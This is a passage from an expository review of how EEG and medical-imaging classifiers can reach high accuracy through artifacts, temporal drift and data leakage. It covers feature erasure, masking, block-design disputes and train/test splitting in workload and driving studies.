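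Wong and colleagues do consider artifacts when a result doesn't fit the pattern. The frontmost electrodes did relatively poorly in the computer-use dataset, and they suggest that eye and face movements interfered. Electrodes at the sides of the head did unusually well in a dataset that also varied physical activity, and they suggest that the models detected body movement. Both explanations may be correct, but eye activity can also improve prediction, since blink rate tends to fall with workload. The frontal electrodes could rank highly for that reason.

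### Erasing a feature inside a network

A network that takes raw EEG has no separate theta or alpha input to remove, so researchers have to find the feature inside the network. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) reports an audit of three foundation models on five clinical tasks, including detecting depression and classifying sleep stages. The audit covers 63 standard EEG features, or 945 combinations of model, task and feature.

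For each combination, the researchers trained a linear model to predict the feature from the network's internal activity, one layer at a time. They counted the feature as encoded if the model did clearly better than it could on shuffled or random values, as it did for 847 combinations (89.6%).

A network may encode a feature without using it. The researchers therefore went to the layer where the prediction had worked best, removed the part of the activity that varied with the feature, and let the rest of the network run as usual. For a feature with a single value per recording, the edit is:

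$$h' = h - u\,u^{\top}(h - \mu), \qquad u = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}[h, z]}{\lVert \mathrm{Cov}[h, z] \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the internal activity, $\mu$ is its average, $z$ is the value of the feature, and $u$ is the direction in which the activity varies with the feature. The researchers counted a feature as used if removing it reduced performance significantly, and by more than removing a random direction did. By this standard, the networks used the feature in 648 combinations (68.6%). In another 199 (21.1%), they encoded it but did not measurably use it.

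The audit shows that finding a feature inside a network doesn't establish that the network uses it. The 68.6% figure may still be too high. Erasing a random direction is a weak control, because a random direction usually contains little of a network's activity, while the direction erased for a feature tends to contain a lot. EEG features also overlap, so erasing one partly removes others correlated with it. When the researchers kept only one feature from each highly correlated group, the average effects hardly changed. That rules out double counting in the averages, but it doesn't identify which feature in a group the network was using.

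Some of the edits probably did more damage than intended. LaBraM scored 0.700 on one seizure task, and erasing any one of six features lowered that score by 0.529, the largest drop in the audit. Such identical drops may mean that the later layers are failing because the edited activity is unfamiliar, much as BrainOmni failed on zeros. The method can also miss features that a network uses in more complicated ways, because it removes only linear information.

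### Why using alpha power isn't enough

Even if the erasure worked perfectly and proved that a network uses alpha power, that power would include any muscle activity in the alpha band, because the audit calculates its features from the scalp recording.

A small example shows why erasure can't separate the two. Let measured alpha power be $z = b + m$, where $b$ comes from the brain and $m$ from the jaw muscles. The two are uncorrelated and have the same variance. A network stores them in separate units, and its output depends only on $m$, so it is purely a muscle detector. Both units covary equally with $z$, so the erasure removes their shared direction and leaves

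$$b' = \frac{b - m}{2}, \qquad m' = \frac{m - b}{2}$$

The output's correlation with $m$ falls from 1 to about 0.71. Performance drops, which correctly shows that the network uses information related to alpha power. But a network that relied only on $b$ would lose exactly as much, so the audit cannot distinguish a brain detector from a muscle detector. Even if all of the alpha came from the brain, it could track time on task instead of the condition of interest.

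The last part of the audit has the same limitation. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the features that each network used. On average, it recovered 79.3% of the network's advantage over random features, and for depression it recovered nearly all of it. Band power alone distinguished depressed from healthy people with an AUC of 0.981. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) These results help explain what the networks rely on, but they could look the same if one group had clenched their jaws more.

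### Removing the part that should matter

Researchers in medical imaging have often run the reverse test. They remove the part of the image that a doctor would examine and check whether a classifier still works. If it does, something else in the images predicts the diagnosis, and the researchers can detect this without guessing beforehand what it is.

In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues trained networks to recognise malignant skin lesions after covering each lesion with a black box, which usually hid at least 70% of the picture. The networks still did much better than chance. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.711, compared with 0.863 for networks trained on the full pictures. Entirely black pictures gave 0.5, the level of chance.

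A follow-up, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020), replaced everything outside the lesion with the average of the training pictures. When a black box also covered the lesion, the AUC fell to 0.598, so more than half of the advantage over chance had come from the surroundings. The remaining advantage is curious, because the pictures should have differed only in the size and position of the box. Larger lesions needed larger boxes, and malignant lesions tend to be larger, so the box itself may have helped the classifier recognize malignancy.

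Identifying the artifact was harder than detecting that there was one. The researchers labelled seven candidates by hand, including rulers, hair and ink marks, but each correlated only modestly with the diagnosis. They suspected that the networks were combining several weak cues or detecting equipment differences too subtle for people to see.

In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) applied the idea to early COVID-19 classifiers, many with reported accuracies above 90%. Most of the classifiers were trained on COVID-19 images from one collection and other images from elsewhere. Maguolo and Nanni blacked out the centre of each X-ray, hiding most of the lungs, and trained a network to identify which collection the image came from. The AUC was above 0.92 for every pair of collections. A classifier trained on such a mixture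 could therefore appear to detect COVID-19 by recognising the collection. The driving study has a similar weakness, since the recordings of each manoeuvre came from particular drives.

These experiments trained networks on masked images, so they show that an artifact was available, but a network trained on full images might have ignored it. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) tested this directly by training networks on full chest X-rays and masking only the test images. For all five conditions studied, the networks did better on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs. For three, including pneumonia, performance on the lungs alone was close to or below chance.

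Part of the drop in performance may come from the mask itself. A pair of lungs on a black background looks very different from a normal X-ray. The precise outline also removes nearby areas that a doctor would want to see, such as the heart or fluid at the edge of a lung. When Sourget and colleagues widened the outline by 50 pixels, in images 512 pixels across, performance recovered almost completely.

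Networks trained and tested on chest X-rays with a box over the lungs still detected pneumonia with an AUC of at least 0.74. A classifier given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.60, so those three facts don't account for the networks' performance. The results for photographs of the eye were more reassuring. When the optic disc, where doctors look for glaucoma, was masked, networks reached an AUC of only 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the shape of the mask.

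The reverse test is harder to interpret for EEG. Blacking out a lesion removes it completely, but activity from the motor cortex reaches electrodes all over the head. A classifier that still recognises hand movements without the central electrodes may be using an artifact or picking up the same brain rhythm at electrodes further away.

### The driving study's ablation

Askari and colleagues trained separate classifiers on each type of sensor and each pair:

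| Sensors | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None (always answering "brake") | 35.9% |
| GSR | 40.59% |
| EMG | 59.83% |
| EMG and GSR | 64.14% |
| EEG | 72.85% |
| EEG and GSR | 74.59% |
| EEG and EMG | 76.15% |
| All three | 80.91% |

Askari and colleagues conclude that the sensors complement each other, and the table mostly supports this, but the exact gains are less certain. Adding GSR to EEG gains only 1.7 points, while adding it to EEG and EMG gains 4.8, even though a sensor usually contributes less when others are already in use. GSR may be most useful in combination with muscle activity (EMG), but they describe tuning only the full classifier, which could have put the classifiers with fewer sensors at a disadvantage.

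The Shapley formula can also divide accuracy among the sensors, because the table covers every combination of them. Of the 45 points gained over always answering "brake", EEG gets 58%, EMG 32% and GSR 9%. The paper's summed SHAP values gave EEG 75%, EMG 19% and GSR 5%. Those values divide up the outputs of a single model, whereas the accuracy calculation compares separately trained classifiers. The accuracy calculation is the better measure of how useful the sensors are, and it gives muscle activity a much larger role.

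EMG alone beats the "brake" baseline by 24 points, but removing it from the full classifier lowers accuracy by only 6 points. Much of the information EMG provides about the manoeuvre must therefore also be available from the other sensors, mainly EEG. This may be because the brain activity that controls a movement identifies it as well as the movement does, because the scalp electrodes pick up muscle activity and eye movements, or because every sensor drifts over a session and so helps to identify the drive. The accuracies are consistent with all three explanations. EEG's 72.85% shows that the scalp recordings help tell the manoeuvres apart in this dataset, but signal changes caused by a dried-out electrode could help in the same way.

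A reverse ablation would be more informative here, and it could remove time instead of electrodes. Askari and colleagues could train the same classifier on two seconds of EEG from well before each pedestrian stepped out, when the driver had no reason to brake. If the classifier still beat 36% by a wide margin, it would probably be recognising the drive. Even that result would not be conclusive, because drivers who had already braked for several pedestrians might have been expecting another.

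## What can be learned from controls built around a suspected artifact?

An adversarial control is a test designed to succeed if a classifier relies on a named artifact. Running the driving classifier on EEG from before the pedestrian stepped out would be an example. To design such a test, a researcher names a regularity that could explain the classifier's accuracy and works out what the classifier would do if it relied on that regularity. Much of the evidence on these tests comes from a dispute over whether EEG reveals what kind of picture a person is looking at.

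### Pictures shown in blocks

For *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification* (2016), Spampinato and colleagues showed six people 2,000 photographs from 40 categories. They used a block design, showing all 50 photographs of a category in a row, for half a second each, with a ten-second blank screen between categories. A neural network then identified the category from less than half a second of EEG with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The best earlier result they cited was 29%, for at most 12 categories. Later papers reported up to 97% on the same recordings, according to *Decoding Brain Signals from Rapid-Event EEG for Visual Analysis Using Deep Learning*.

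Spampinato and colleagues trained on 80% of the photographs and used the rest for validation and testing. Each test photograph therefore came from a 25-second block that had also supplied about 40 training examples. EEG drifts, so recordings made seconds apart resemble each other more than recordings made minutes apart. A network could therefore identify the category by recognising the block, regardless of which photograph was shown.

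Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, found a first sign of this in the original recordings. When they gave the network only one reading from each electrode, taken at a random moment while the picture was showing, it still reached 92.9% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the full window. The brain takes hundreds of milliseconds to recognise an object, so a single random moment should have been much less useful.

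They then recorded one person looking at the same photographs, once in blocks and once in random order. They also reanalyzed the random-order recordings, giving all 50 pictures between two blank screens the same arbitrary label. These labels are unrelated to the pictures and only mark the time.

| Order of pictures | Label to predict | Linear classifier, unfiltered EEG | Neural network, filtered EEG |
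| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By category | Category | 100.0% | 60.5% |
| Random | Category | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Random | Arbitrary, one per block | 100.0% | 47.7% |

The filter kept frequencies from 14 to 71 Hz, which removes slow drift in the voltage. Spampinato's group had described such a filter in their paper but told Li and colleagues by email that they hadn't applied it.

Randomising the order brought both classifiers down to chance. Both learned the arbitrary labels easily, so they could tell the blocks apart without using the pictures. In the longer published version, *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, Li and colleagues extended the experiment to six people. With filtered EEG, the network averaged 53.4% on categories shown in blocks and 53.3% on arbitrary labels. One participant sat through the blocks three times, once in a different order. Classifiers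 trained on one run and tested on another beat chance only if the order was the same and the EEG was unfiltered, as expected if they were estimating how much of the session had passed.

The same procedure works for other artifacts. A researcher builds a test set in which the artifact no longer predicts the label, and if accuracy falls to chance, that is evidence that the classifier relied on the artifact. A test set in which the artifact predicts the wrong label is more informative, because a classifier that relies on the artifact will do worse than chance, which noisy data or tired participants would not easily explain.

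In existing datasets, the pattern of errors may be a clue. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a classifier of imagined handwriting tended to confuse neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g, as well as letters with similar shapes. If the participants went through the alphabet in order, these neighbours were also recorded close together in time.

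### The defenders' reply

In *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues conceded that drift had inflated the original accuracy. After filtering, the original network reached at most 21.8%, and a newer one reached 48.8%. They argued that the remaining accuracy was genuine.

Palazzo and colleagues' main evidence was a control that uses periods when the process being studied can't be present. No photograph is shown during the blank screen between two blocks, but any slow drift should continue through it. A classifier that relies on drift should therefore assign the blank period to the category shown just before or just after it. Random guesses would do so 5% of the time, and the filtered classifiers did so between 3.8% and 9.1% of the time. Palazzo and colleagues concluded that drift had little influence.

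The reasoning is sound, and later work confirms that drift can have the predicted effect. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, divided recordings of people listening to speech into 40 artificial blocks. They trained a network on 34 and tested it on the other six. It assigned 78% of the test samples to a block adjacent in time to the one they came from.

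But a blank screen also changes what the eyes, face and visual cortex are doing, and the classifiers had never been trained on blank screens, so they may have failed to apply what they had learned about each block. The recordings came from four sessions of ten categories each, so a classifier that could identify only the session would have picked a neighbouring category 20% of the time. Either the filtered recordings hardly differed between sessions, or the classifiers didn't work on the unfamiliar input. Flashing scrambled photographs at the usual rate at the end of each block would have been a fairer test.

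Palazzo and colleagues also tried random order, and their classifiers' accuracy fell to chance too. They blame the design, because at half a second per picture the response to one overlaps the response to the next, and people who see a jumble of pictures may stop thinking about categories. They add that Li and colleagues recorded for over 23 minutes without reporting a break, while the original sessions took about four minutes by their count. Boredom could weaken the response to the pictures and leave mostly drift.

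This is a reasonable objection to the experiment by Li and colleagues, but it provides no positive evidence. The defenders had no recordings in which their classifiers still worked when the time of recording couldn't help predict the label. Their strongest point is that arbitrary labels were harder to predict in their data. At 14 to 70 Hz, their newer network scored 40.5% on categories shown in blocks and 15.8% on arbitrary labels. The gap of nearly 25 points might come from the pictures. However, the random-order experiment had half as many training recordings, which would also lower the second figure. They describe it as having 20 blocks, so guessing would give 5%, not the 2.5% they assume.

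Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2020), in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, addressed the shortage of data by showing one person 1,000 pictures from each of the 40 categories in random order. Accuracy was above chance by a small but statistically significant margin, so EEG seems to contain a little information about the category. The objection about attention still applies, because 40,000 pictures must have been tedious to watch.

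A classifier could also be using expectation, rather than vision or drift. *NeuroStream* points out that someone who has just seen a run of pictures from one category expects another. That expectation is brain activity related to the category, but the picture on the screen didn't evoke it. Whether it counts as an artifact depends on whether the claim is to decode what people see or what they have in mind. *NeuroStream* suggests spreading each category over several smaller blocks. Researchers could then keep whole blocks for testing, which would control for drift but not expectation. *CrossPT-EEG* (2024) uses a weaker remedy, training on the first 30 images of each category and testing on the last 20. If those 50 images appear in one run, the training and test images still share a block.

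Both sides agree that the original 82.9% accuracy was inflated. I think the defenders have shown that slow voltage drift does not fully explain the 40% to 50% accuracy that remained after filtering, but they have not shown that the classifiers detect brain responses to the pictures.

### Brain maps for the disputed classifiers

The original paper left for future work the question of which brain areas and frequency bands mattered. A follow-up by Palazzo and others, *Decoding Brain Representations by Multimodal Learning of Neural Activity and Visual Features* (2018), supplied maps based on the same recordings. As Li and colleagues describe them, the maps scored each electrode by how much accuracy fell when the researchers removed its information. Li and colleagues accept this method in principle but object that, with a block design, the maps can show only where the differences between blocks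 were recorded. On random-order data the maps would be blank, because there would be no accuracy above chance to lose.

The 2020 reply appeals more clearly to plausibility. Palazzo and colleagues got their best results from gamma activity at 55 to 95 Hz, which they consider consistent with research linking gamma to attention, working memory and perception. Yet the experiments with paralysed volunteers showed that muscles supply most of the scalp power above 20 Hz. If someone's jaw or brow was a little tenser during one block than the next, the difference would show up in the gamma band.

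Gamma can carry a slow drift, although they also argue that it is too fast to do so. An oscillation that repeats 70 times a second can stay strong for minutes, and a classifier can use its strength to recognise the block. Xu and colleagues could identify blocks from any frequency band.

### Training on the artifact alone

Another control is to train a classifier on recordings that contain the artifact but not the process. If it does nearly as well as the main classifier, the main classifier's accuracy is no longer evidence for the process.

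Xu and colleagues put a 64-electrode cap on each of ten watermelons and recorded each one for over an hour. A watermelon has no brain activity, but the electrodes and amplifier still drift. They cut the recordings into blocks and labelled them as if the watermelons had taken part in three well-known experiments, then trained a simple network on each set of labels.

| Experiment imitated | Guessing | Test samples from the same blocks as training samples | Test samples from other blocks |
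| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Viewing pictures (40 categories) | 2.5% | 88.8% | not possible, one block per category |
| Emotion (4 categories) | 25% | 88.7% | 24.7% |
| Listening to the left or right | 50% | 82.7% | 50.0% |

Picture labels were decoded slightly more accurately from EEG recordings of watermelons than from those of Spampinato's participants. This is strong evidence against combining a block design with training and test data from the same blocks, but not against every classifier trained that way. Xu and colleagues say that many EEG decoding studies don't depend on this artifact.

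A control trained only on the suspected artifact is easier to interpret when it fails. If a network trained only on the eye electrodes can't tell left turns from right turns, the signals from those electrodes are unlikely to explain the main classifier's accuracy. If it can, the main classifier may still not use eye signals. In the driving study, a classifier that used only muscle activity reached 59.83% accuracy, but this doesn't show how much the EEG classifier relied on muscle activity to predict the driver's intention.

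Comparing the errors of an eye classifier and an EEG classifier would help show whether the EEG classifier relies on eye movements. Suppose each gets 80% of left and right turns correct. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4% of turns. If the EEG classifier is using the same eye movements, both could be wrong on up to 20%, mostly when the driver looked in the opposite direction to the turn. Some overlap is likely even if it isn't using them, because a driver's distraction may cause both to make errors.

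### Adding the artifact to clean recordings

A researcher can test whether an existing classifier responds to an artifact by adding the artifact to test recordings that lack it. The classifier fails if its outputs shift towards the label that the artifact predicts. The spurious score in the planted-tag experiments measures this shift. A good test also includes an equally large but irrelevant change for comparison, like the random patches in DeGrave and colleagues' X-ray experiment.

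The method suits EEG well because voltages from the eyes and the brain add up at each electrode. A researcher could record a participant blinking at rest, take the average blink at every electrode, and add it to a stretch of EEG without blinks. For comparison, they could add the same voltages with the electrodes shuffled. If only the realistic blink moves the output towards "low workload", the classifier is probably using blinks.

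In a similar-looking experiment, Palazzo and colleagues, who defend the block design, deliberately filtered their data the wrong way, across electrodes instead of over time, which imposed a regular pattern on the recordings. They trained and tested classifiers on the altered data, and the network that Li and colleagues had used scored 66.8% on categories in blocks and 47.2% on arbitrary labels. This confirms that networks can exploit a strong pattern in time, but it doesn't show whether the earlier classifiers did. To test that, Palazzo and colleagues would have had to leave those classifiers unchanged and transfer the drift from one block to the test pictures from another.

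### A second network that looks for the artifact

In the last control, the researcher trains a second network to predict the artifact, for example gaze direction or the person's identity, from the classifier's internal representation of each recording. If the second network succeeds, the representation contains the artifact, but, as in the feature-erasure audit, this does not show that the classifier uses it.

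A stronger version trains the two networks against each other:

$$\min_{f,\,c}\;\max_{d}\;\Bigl[L_{\text{label}}\bigl(c(f(x)),\,y\bigr)-\lambda\,L_{\text{artifact}}\bigl(d(f(x)),\,a\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $f$ turns a recording $x$ into a representation, $c$ predicts the label $y$ from it, and $d$, the second network, predicts the artifact $a$ from it. Each $L$ is a prediction error. Training adjusts $d$ to reduce its own error, and adjusts $f$ so that the representation can still be used to predict the label but is hard to use to predict the artifact. $\lambda$ sets how heavily the training of $f$ penalises accurate predictions by $d$.

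If accuracy stays high and a new, more powerful network also fails to find the artifact in the finished representation, the label can be predicted without the artifact. Without that check, the artifact may still be present, and the second network used in training may have been too weak to find it. The result applies only to the newly trained classifier, and the original may still depend on the artifact.

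A fall in accuracy is ambiguous because the procedure can also remove genuine signal. Suppose theta power and a low blink rate each have a correlation of 0.7 with workload and are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation with each other is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If a researcher subtracts from theta everything that blinking predicts, theta's correlation with workload falls from 0.70 to 0.41, even though all of the theta came from the brain. A stricter requirement is that the representation contain no information about blinking at all. Any output that tracks workload violates this requirement, because workload itself predicts blinking.

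Removing identity can be even more destructive. In a depression study, each person is either a patient or a healthy control, so identity determines the label. A representation with no information about identity therefore has no information about diagnosis in that dataset. Removing identity is much safer in a workload experiment where everyone does both the easy and the hard task, because identity alone doesn't predict the label.

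Attempts to train networks to ignore artifacts have had modest results. Bissoto, Valle and Avila tried this with skin-lesion networks and seven artifacts they had labelled by hand, and concluded that current methods were not ready to solve the problem. Xu and colleagues suggest that training networks to ignore differences between recordings might reduce their reliance on drift, but didn't test this.

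### A proposal for workload and steering

None of the workload and steering studies described so far tested their classifiers with this set of controls. The designs below are proposals.

For workload, the researcher would mix short easy and hard blocks throughout the session and hold out whole blocks for testing. The classifier would also have to label the seconds just before each block, when the participant doesn't yet know how hard it will be. Any success there would have to come from something other than task effort, such as drift or a predictable block order. A second classifier, trained only on eye electrodes and brow muscles, would show how much those sources could explain. If they could explain a lot, the researcher would add recorded blinks to clean stretches of the hard task to test whether the main classifier uses them. Some test blocks would also reverse the pairing used in training,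 with the easy task on a crowded screen and the hard task on a sparse one.

For steering, the most useful test would separate gaze from intention. Alavi and colleagues could train their network on ordinary simulated drives, then test it on drives in which participants imagine steering through each bend while looking at a marker on the opposite side. If the network relies on gaze, it will classify most left turns as right and vice versa. If it relies on the intention to steer, it should remain accurate. A result near chance would be hard to interpret, because looking away from a bend is unnatural and might also disrupt the intention.

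On real roads, as in the experiment by Alosaimi and colleagues, the turning car also shakes the cap and its cables. A watermelon in the passenger seat, fitted with the same cap, would record that movement without any signals from a driver. A human passenger would add the glances towards the turn without the arm movements, although experienced drivers may find it hard not to imagine steering.

Each of these tests covers only the artifact it was designed for. In the handwriting experiment, the obvious correction is to present the letters in random order, which would stop a classifier from using the time. But the participants began writing as soon as a letter appeared on the screen, so a classifier could still identify the letter from the brain's response to seeing it, a problem the same paper also names. A researcher who had considered only drift would have randomised the order, seen that accuracy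 stayed high, and attributed this to the imagined hand movement.

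## What does testing on new people, sessions and sites show?

An adversarial control can only detect an artifact that someone has thought of. Testing a classifier on new people, on another day or at another hospital disrupts many regularities at once, so it can also expose artifacts nobody suspected. But the test works only if the training and test recordings come from different people, days or hospitals, and in much EEG research they don't.

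### Recognising the person

EEG researchers usually cut each recording into samples of a few seconds, because a classifier needs many examples. If they assign these samples to the training and test sets at random, every person ends up in both. Samples from the same person resemble each other more than they resemble other people's samples, so a classifier can learn to recognise the person and output that person's label. Researchers call this data leakage, because the training set contains information about the test set.

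*Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect by training the same networks with both kinds of split. One network had to distinguish 49 people with dementia due to Alzheimer's disease from 49 people who complained of memory problems but had no measurable impairment. With a random split of two-second samples, it was 99.8% accurate. With a split that kept each person's samples together, accuracy fell to 53.0% (95% confidence interval 43.1% to 64.8%), which is consistent with guessing. The recordings and the network's design were the same, so nearly all of the accuracy above chance came from recognising people.

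Another network's task was to detect epileptic seizures in 14 patients. Every patient had samples with and without a seizure, so recognising the patient wasn't enough to determine the label, and the network's score fell less, from 79.1% to 65.1%. The network may have learned what a seizure looks like in each patient, or recognised samples from a seizure that was partly in the training data.

This kind of leakage is common. Brookshire and colleagues found that only 17 of 63 papers using deep networks to detect disorders from EEG clearly avoided it. *Computer-assisted analysis of routine EEG to identify hidden biomarkers of epilepsy* (2023) found that only 22% of the studies it reviewed had even one analysis free of any leakage, and that every study that selected features had used the test data to do so. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* (2026) reports that classifiers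 built on spectral features lost more than 24 points on a group of 121 children when no child's data appeared in both the training and test sets. *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (2026) points out that a better network can't correct a split that puts the same participants in both sets.

### Recognising the moment

In most workload experiments, everyone does both the easy and the hard task, so a classifier gains little from recognising the person. It can gain a lot from recognising when a sample was recorded, because samples recorded seconds apart usually have the same label. If a researcher splits samples 80/20 at random, 96% of test samples have at least one of their immediate neighbours in the training set.

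White and Power (2023), in *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*, varied how many samples came from each trial. Twelve people read, listened to speech or rested in trials of 5, 15 or 60 seconds. The researchers cut these into five-second samples, which gave 1, 3 or 12 per trial. The total amount of data was the same for each trial length. The table gives one classifier's accuracy at telling listening from rest. The classifier used band power and labelled each sample according to the training samples most similar to it.

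| Trial length | Random split | Whole trials held out | Random split, labels of whole trials shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 seconds | 62.8% | 62.8% | about 50% |
| 15 seconds | 65.1% | 61.5% | 54.9% |
| 60 seconds | 78.0% | 51.5% | 76.7% |

The last column shows results with half of the listening trials labeled "rest" and half of the rest trials labeled "listening", so the labels were unrelated to the task. With minute-long trials, the classifier still reached 76.7% accuracy, almost as high as with the real labels. Reading was much easier to distinguish from rest (92.9% with five-second trials), and the random split barely raised the same classifier's accuracy on that task. Leakage therefore inflates accuracy most when the genuine signal is weak.

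White and Power treat the five-second result as the true accuracy and conclude that holding out whole trials underestimates it. They may be right, since five long trials per task provide little variety for training a classifier. However, a minute of listening may not produce the same mental state as five seconds of it, so 62.8% isn't necessarily the true accuracy for the longer trials. White and Power recommend reporting results from both kinds of split, along with the shuffled-label result.

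The size of the inflation also depends on the classifier. *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics* (Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues, 2025) compared four classifiers on n-back recordings from 74 people in three datasets. Each classifier had to distinguish two levels of difficulty, so chance accuracy was 50%. Two classifiers compared how the electrodes varied together, one used band power, and one learned weighted combinations of electrodes that separated the two levels.

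| Classifier | Trained on the first block, tested on later ones | One block held out | Samples shuffled at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electrode covariance, all frequencies | 59.4% | 61.7% | 66.0% |
| Electrode covariance, by band | 65.7% | 67.4% | 74.6% |
| Band power | 62.5% | 65.4% | 73.3% |
| Learned electrode combinations | 65.9% | 69.8% | 85.2% |

The random split added about 7 points to the simplest classifier's score and 19 to the score of the one that adapted most closely to its training data. More training data explains little of this, because holding out one block provides twice as much training data as in the first column but raises scores by only 2 to 4 points. The learned combinations were no better than covariance by band under the strictest test, but the random split made them look like by far the best method.

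Papers often describe their splits too vaguely for a reader to spot the problem. Schroeder and colleagues cite a review in which 93% of workload studies named their validation method but only 25% explained exactly how they divided the data. In *EEG-Based Cognitive Load Classification During Landmark-Based VR Navigation*, An, Cheng and colleagues (2025) divided each person's samples into training and test sets, but they call this validation "participant-wise", which sounds like a test on new people.

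An and colleagues had 46 participants find their way through three virtual cities using maps with three, five or seven landmarks, and the best classifier distinguished three landmarks from seven with 90.8% accuracy. Each person saw each city with only one number of landmarks, so the classifier could have recognised the city's map or the part of the session instead of the mental effort. An and colleagues also found that age, spatial ability and working memory made no significant difference to the classifier's accuracy, and concluded that task demands matter more than individual traits. But a classifier that used electrode drift to recognise the part of the session would probably give the same result, since there is little reason to expect drift to depend on a person's spatial ability.

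### The split in the driving study

Askari and colleagues split their 17,882 samples 80/20 into training and test sets, with the same proportions of the four manoeuvres in each. They don't say that they kept each participant's samples in only one set, and their normalisation suggests that they didn't. They call it "subject-aware" and say that they calculated all its parameters from the training data. If this means that they adjusted each person's signals by that person's own average, everyone in the test set must also have been in the training set.

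With a random split, each of the 30 drivers would have about 477 samples in the training set and 119 in the test set. Each manoeuvre had its own drive, so recognising the drive would reveal the manoeuvre, although recognising only the driver would not. Events within a drive were 5 to 15 seconds apart, so most test samples would be close in time to a training sample with the same label.

Some test samples may have had even closer neighbours in the training set, taken from the same turn. Tao and colleagues planned 36 turns and 48 accelerations per participant, and Askari and colleagues have about 196 turning samples and 82 acceleration samples per driver. That is more than five samples per planned turn but fewer than two per planned acceleration. If five samples came from the same turn and one was in the test set, the chance that none of the other four were in the training set would be 0.2⁴,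 or less than one in 600.

The accuracy of the simpler classifiers is consistent with this. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each sample the most common label among the 15 most similar training samples, reached 64.91%, compared with 56.05% for logistic regression and 53.56% for a support vector machine. In White and Power's experiment, nearest-neighbour classifiers gained the most from leakage. But they can also do better for a legitimate reason, because they can represent patterns that logistic regression can't, so their higher accuracy here is only weak evidence of leakage.

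Askari and colleagues write that their large test set confirms that performance is "robust and generalizable, not an artifact of specific data splits". With 3,577 test samples, the margin of error from random sampling is only about 1.3 points either way, so another random split would probably give a similar accuracy, but it would also put the same drivers and drives in both the training and test sets. They tuned the classifier on further splits of the training data that balanced the manoeuvres, again without saying that they separated drivers. The tuning may therefore have favoured settings that helped the classifier recognise drives.

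The 80.91% accuracy supports the narrower claim that the classifier, given labels for most of the samples from a set of drives, can label the rest fairly well. It doesn't show how the classifier would do with a new driver, with a familiar driver on another day, or on a drive that mixes all the manoeuvres, as real journeys do. Askari and colleagues avoided one common mistake by selecting features using only the training data. Part of the problem with their evaluation came from Tao and colleagues, who evaluated their own baseline classifiers with a random split that balanced only the categories.

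### Testing on another day

Testing the same person on another day changes almost everything about the recording. The researchers refit the cap with fresh gel, and the participant has slept differently. In one of the datasets that Schroeder and colleagues used, 29 people repeated the n-back one and two weeks after their first session. Accuracy was about 10 points higher with only the first day's data than with data from all three days, although the three-day set was three times as large.

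The first day gave higher accuracy even when the researchers held out whole blocks. On that day, each person did all the runs of one difficulty level before starting the next, so any held-out run was close in time to training runs with the same label. The driving recordings have the same structure, so holding out parts of each drive wouldn't be enough to remove the leakage.

The first passive brain-computer interface competition, in 2021, was entirely about testing on another day. (A passive interface estimates the user's mental state instead of taking commands.) Fifteen people did a multitasking test at three levels of difficulty, in three sessions a week apart. Eleven teams had to classify the workload in a session held back for testing. The best results were above the 33% expected from guessing but below 60%.

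Accuracy on new people is still modest. Širca and colleagues (2026) compared seven models on participants held out of training, and the best reached only 60.3% on a working-memory task with two categories. Averaged over all ten tasks, the top six models scored between 64.7% and 70.7%. Driving may be harder than these laboratory tasks. Pušica and colleagues reviewed 83 workload studies and found that the best accuracies dropped significantly in multitasking experiments that raised workload by making subtasks more frequent. A claim of 90% accuracy for workload in a realistic task is therefore a reason to first check how the data were split between training and testing.

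### Artifacts that everyone shares

Testing on new people rules out only the artifacts that differ between people. In the PhysioNet hand-movement recordings, a glance towards the target predicts the correct hand for new participants as well as for training participants. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues and Širca and colleagues both tested on new people, and both still suspected that eye movements influenced their results. The evidence is mixed, however, because the models whose maps pointed most clearly to the eyes failed on new people. A model may learn even a shared artifact in a form that fits only the training participants.

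The experiments by Brookshire and colleagues were designed to expose leakage, but they contain two other possible examples. The people with Alzheimer's disease were ten years older on average than the comparison group (73.9 against 63.9). Since EEG changes with age, a classifier could do better than chance on new people by estimating their age. The network in this experiment evidently didn't, but a more capable one might. For the seizure task, the researchers took the samples without seizures from the beginning of each patient's recording. Signs of fresh electrodes and a wide-awake patient could therefore indicate "no seizure" in every patient, and may account for some of the 65.1% accuracy on new patients.

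A plausible attribution map does little to rule out artifacts of this kind. The ADHD study's best network kept 72.7% accuracy on new children, and its attributions emphasised electrodes at the front and centre of the head, in line with earlier research on ADHD. If children with ADHD blink or fidget more during a recording, a network that detected these movements could also have done well on new children and highlighted the front of the head, so both checks can miss the same artifact.

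In the driving study, every participant drove the same route, with the same events at the same points. The simulator's platform could tilt and slide, so braking may have moved each driver's head and the cap's cables in much the same way. Testing on held-out drivers would leave these regularities in place. Testing on a different route would change the scenery, and switching off the platform would remove its movement.

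Each change therefore tests for different artifacts:

| What changes in the test data | Artifacts it can expose | Artifacts that can survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The people | Individual quirks of the signal, a memorised label for each person | Glances towards a cue, a task order that everyone shares |
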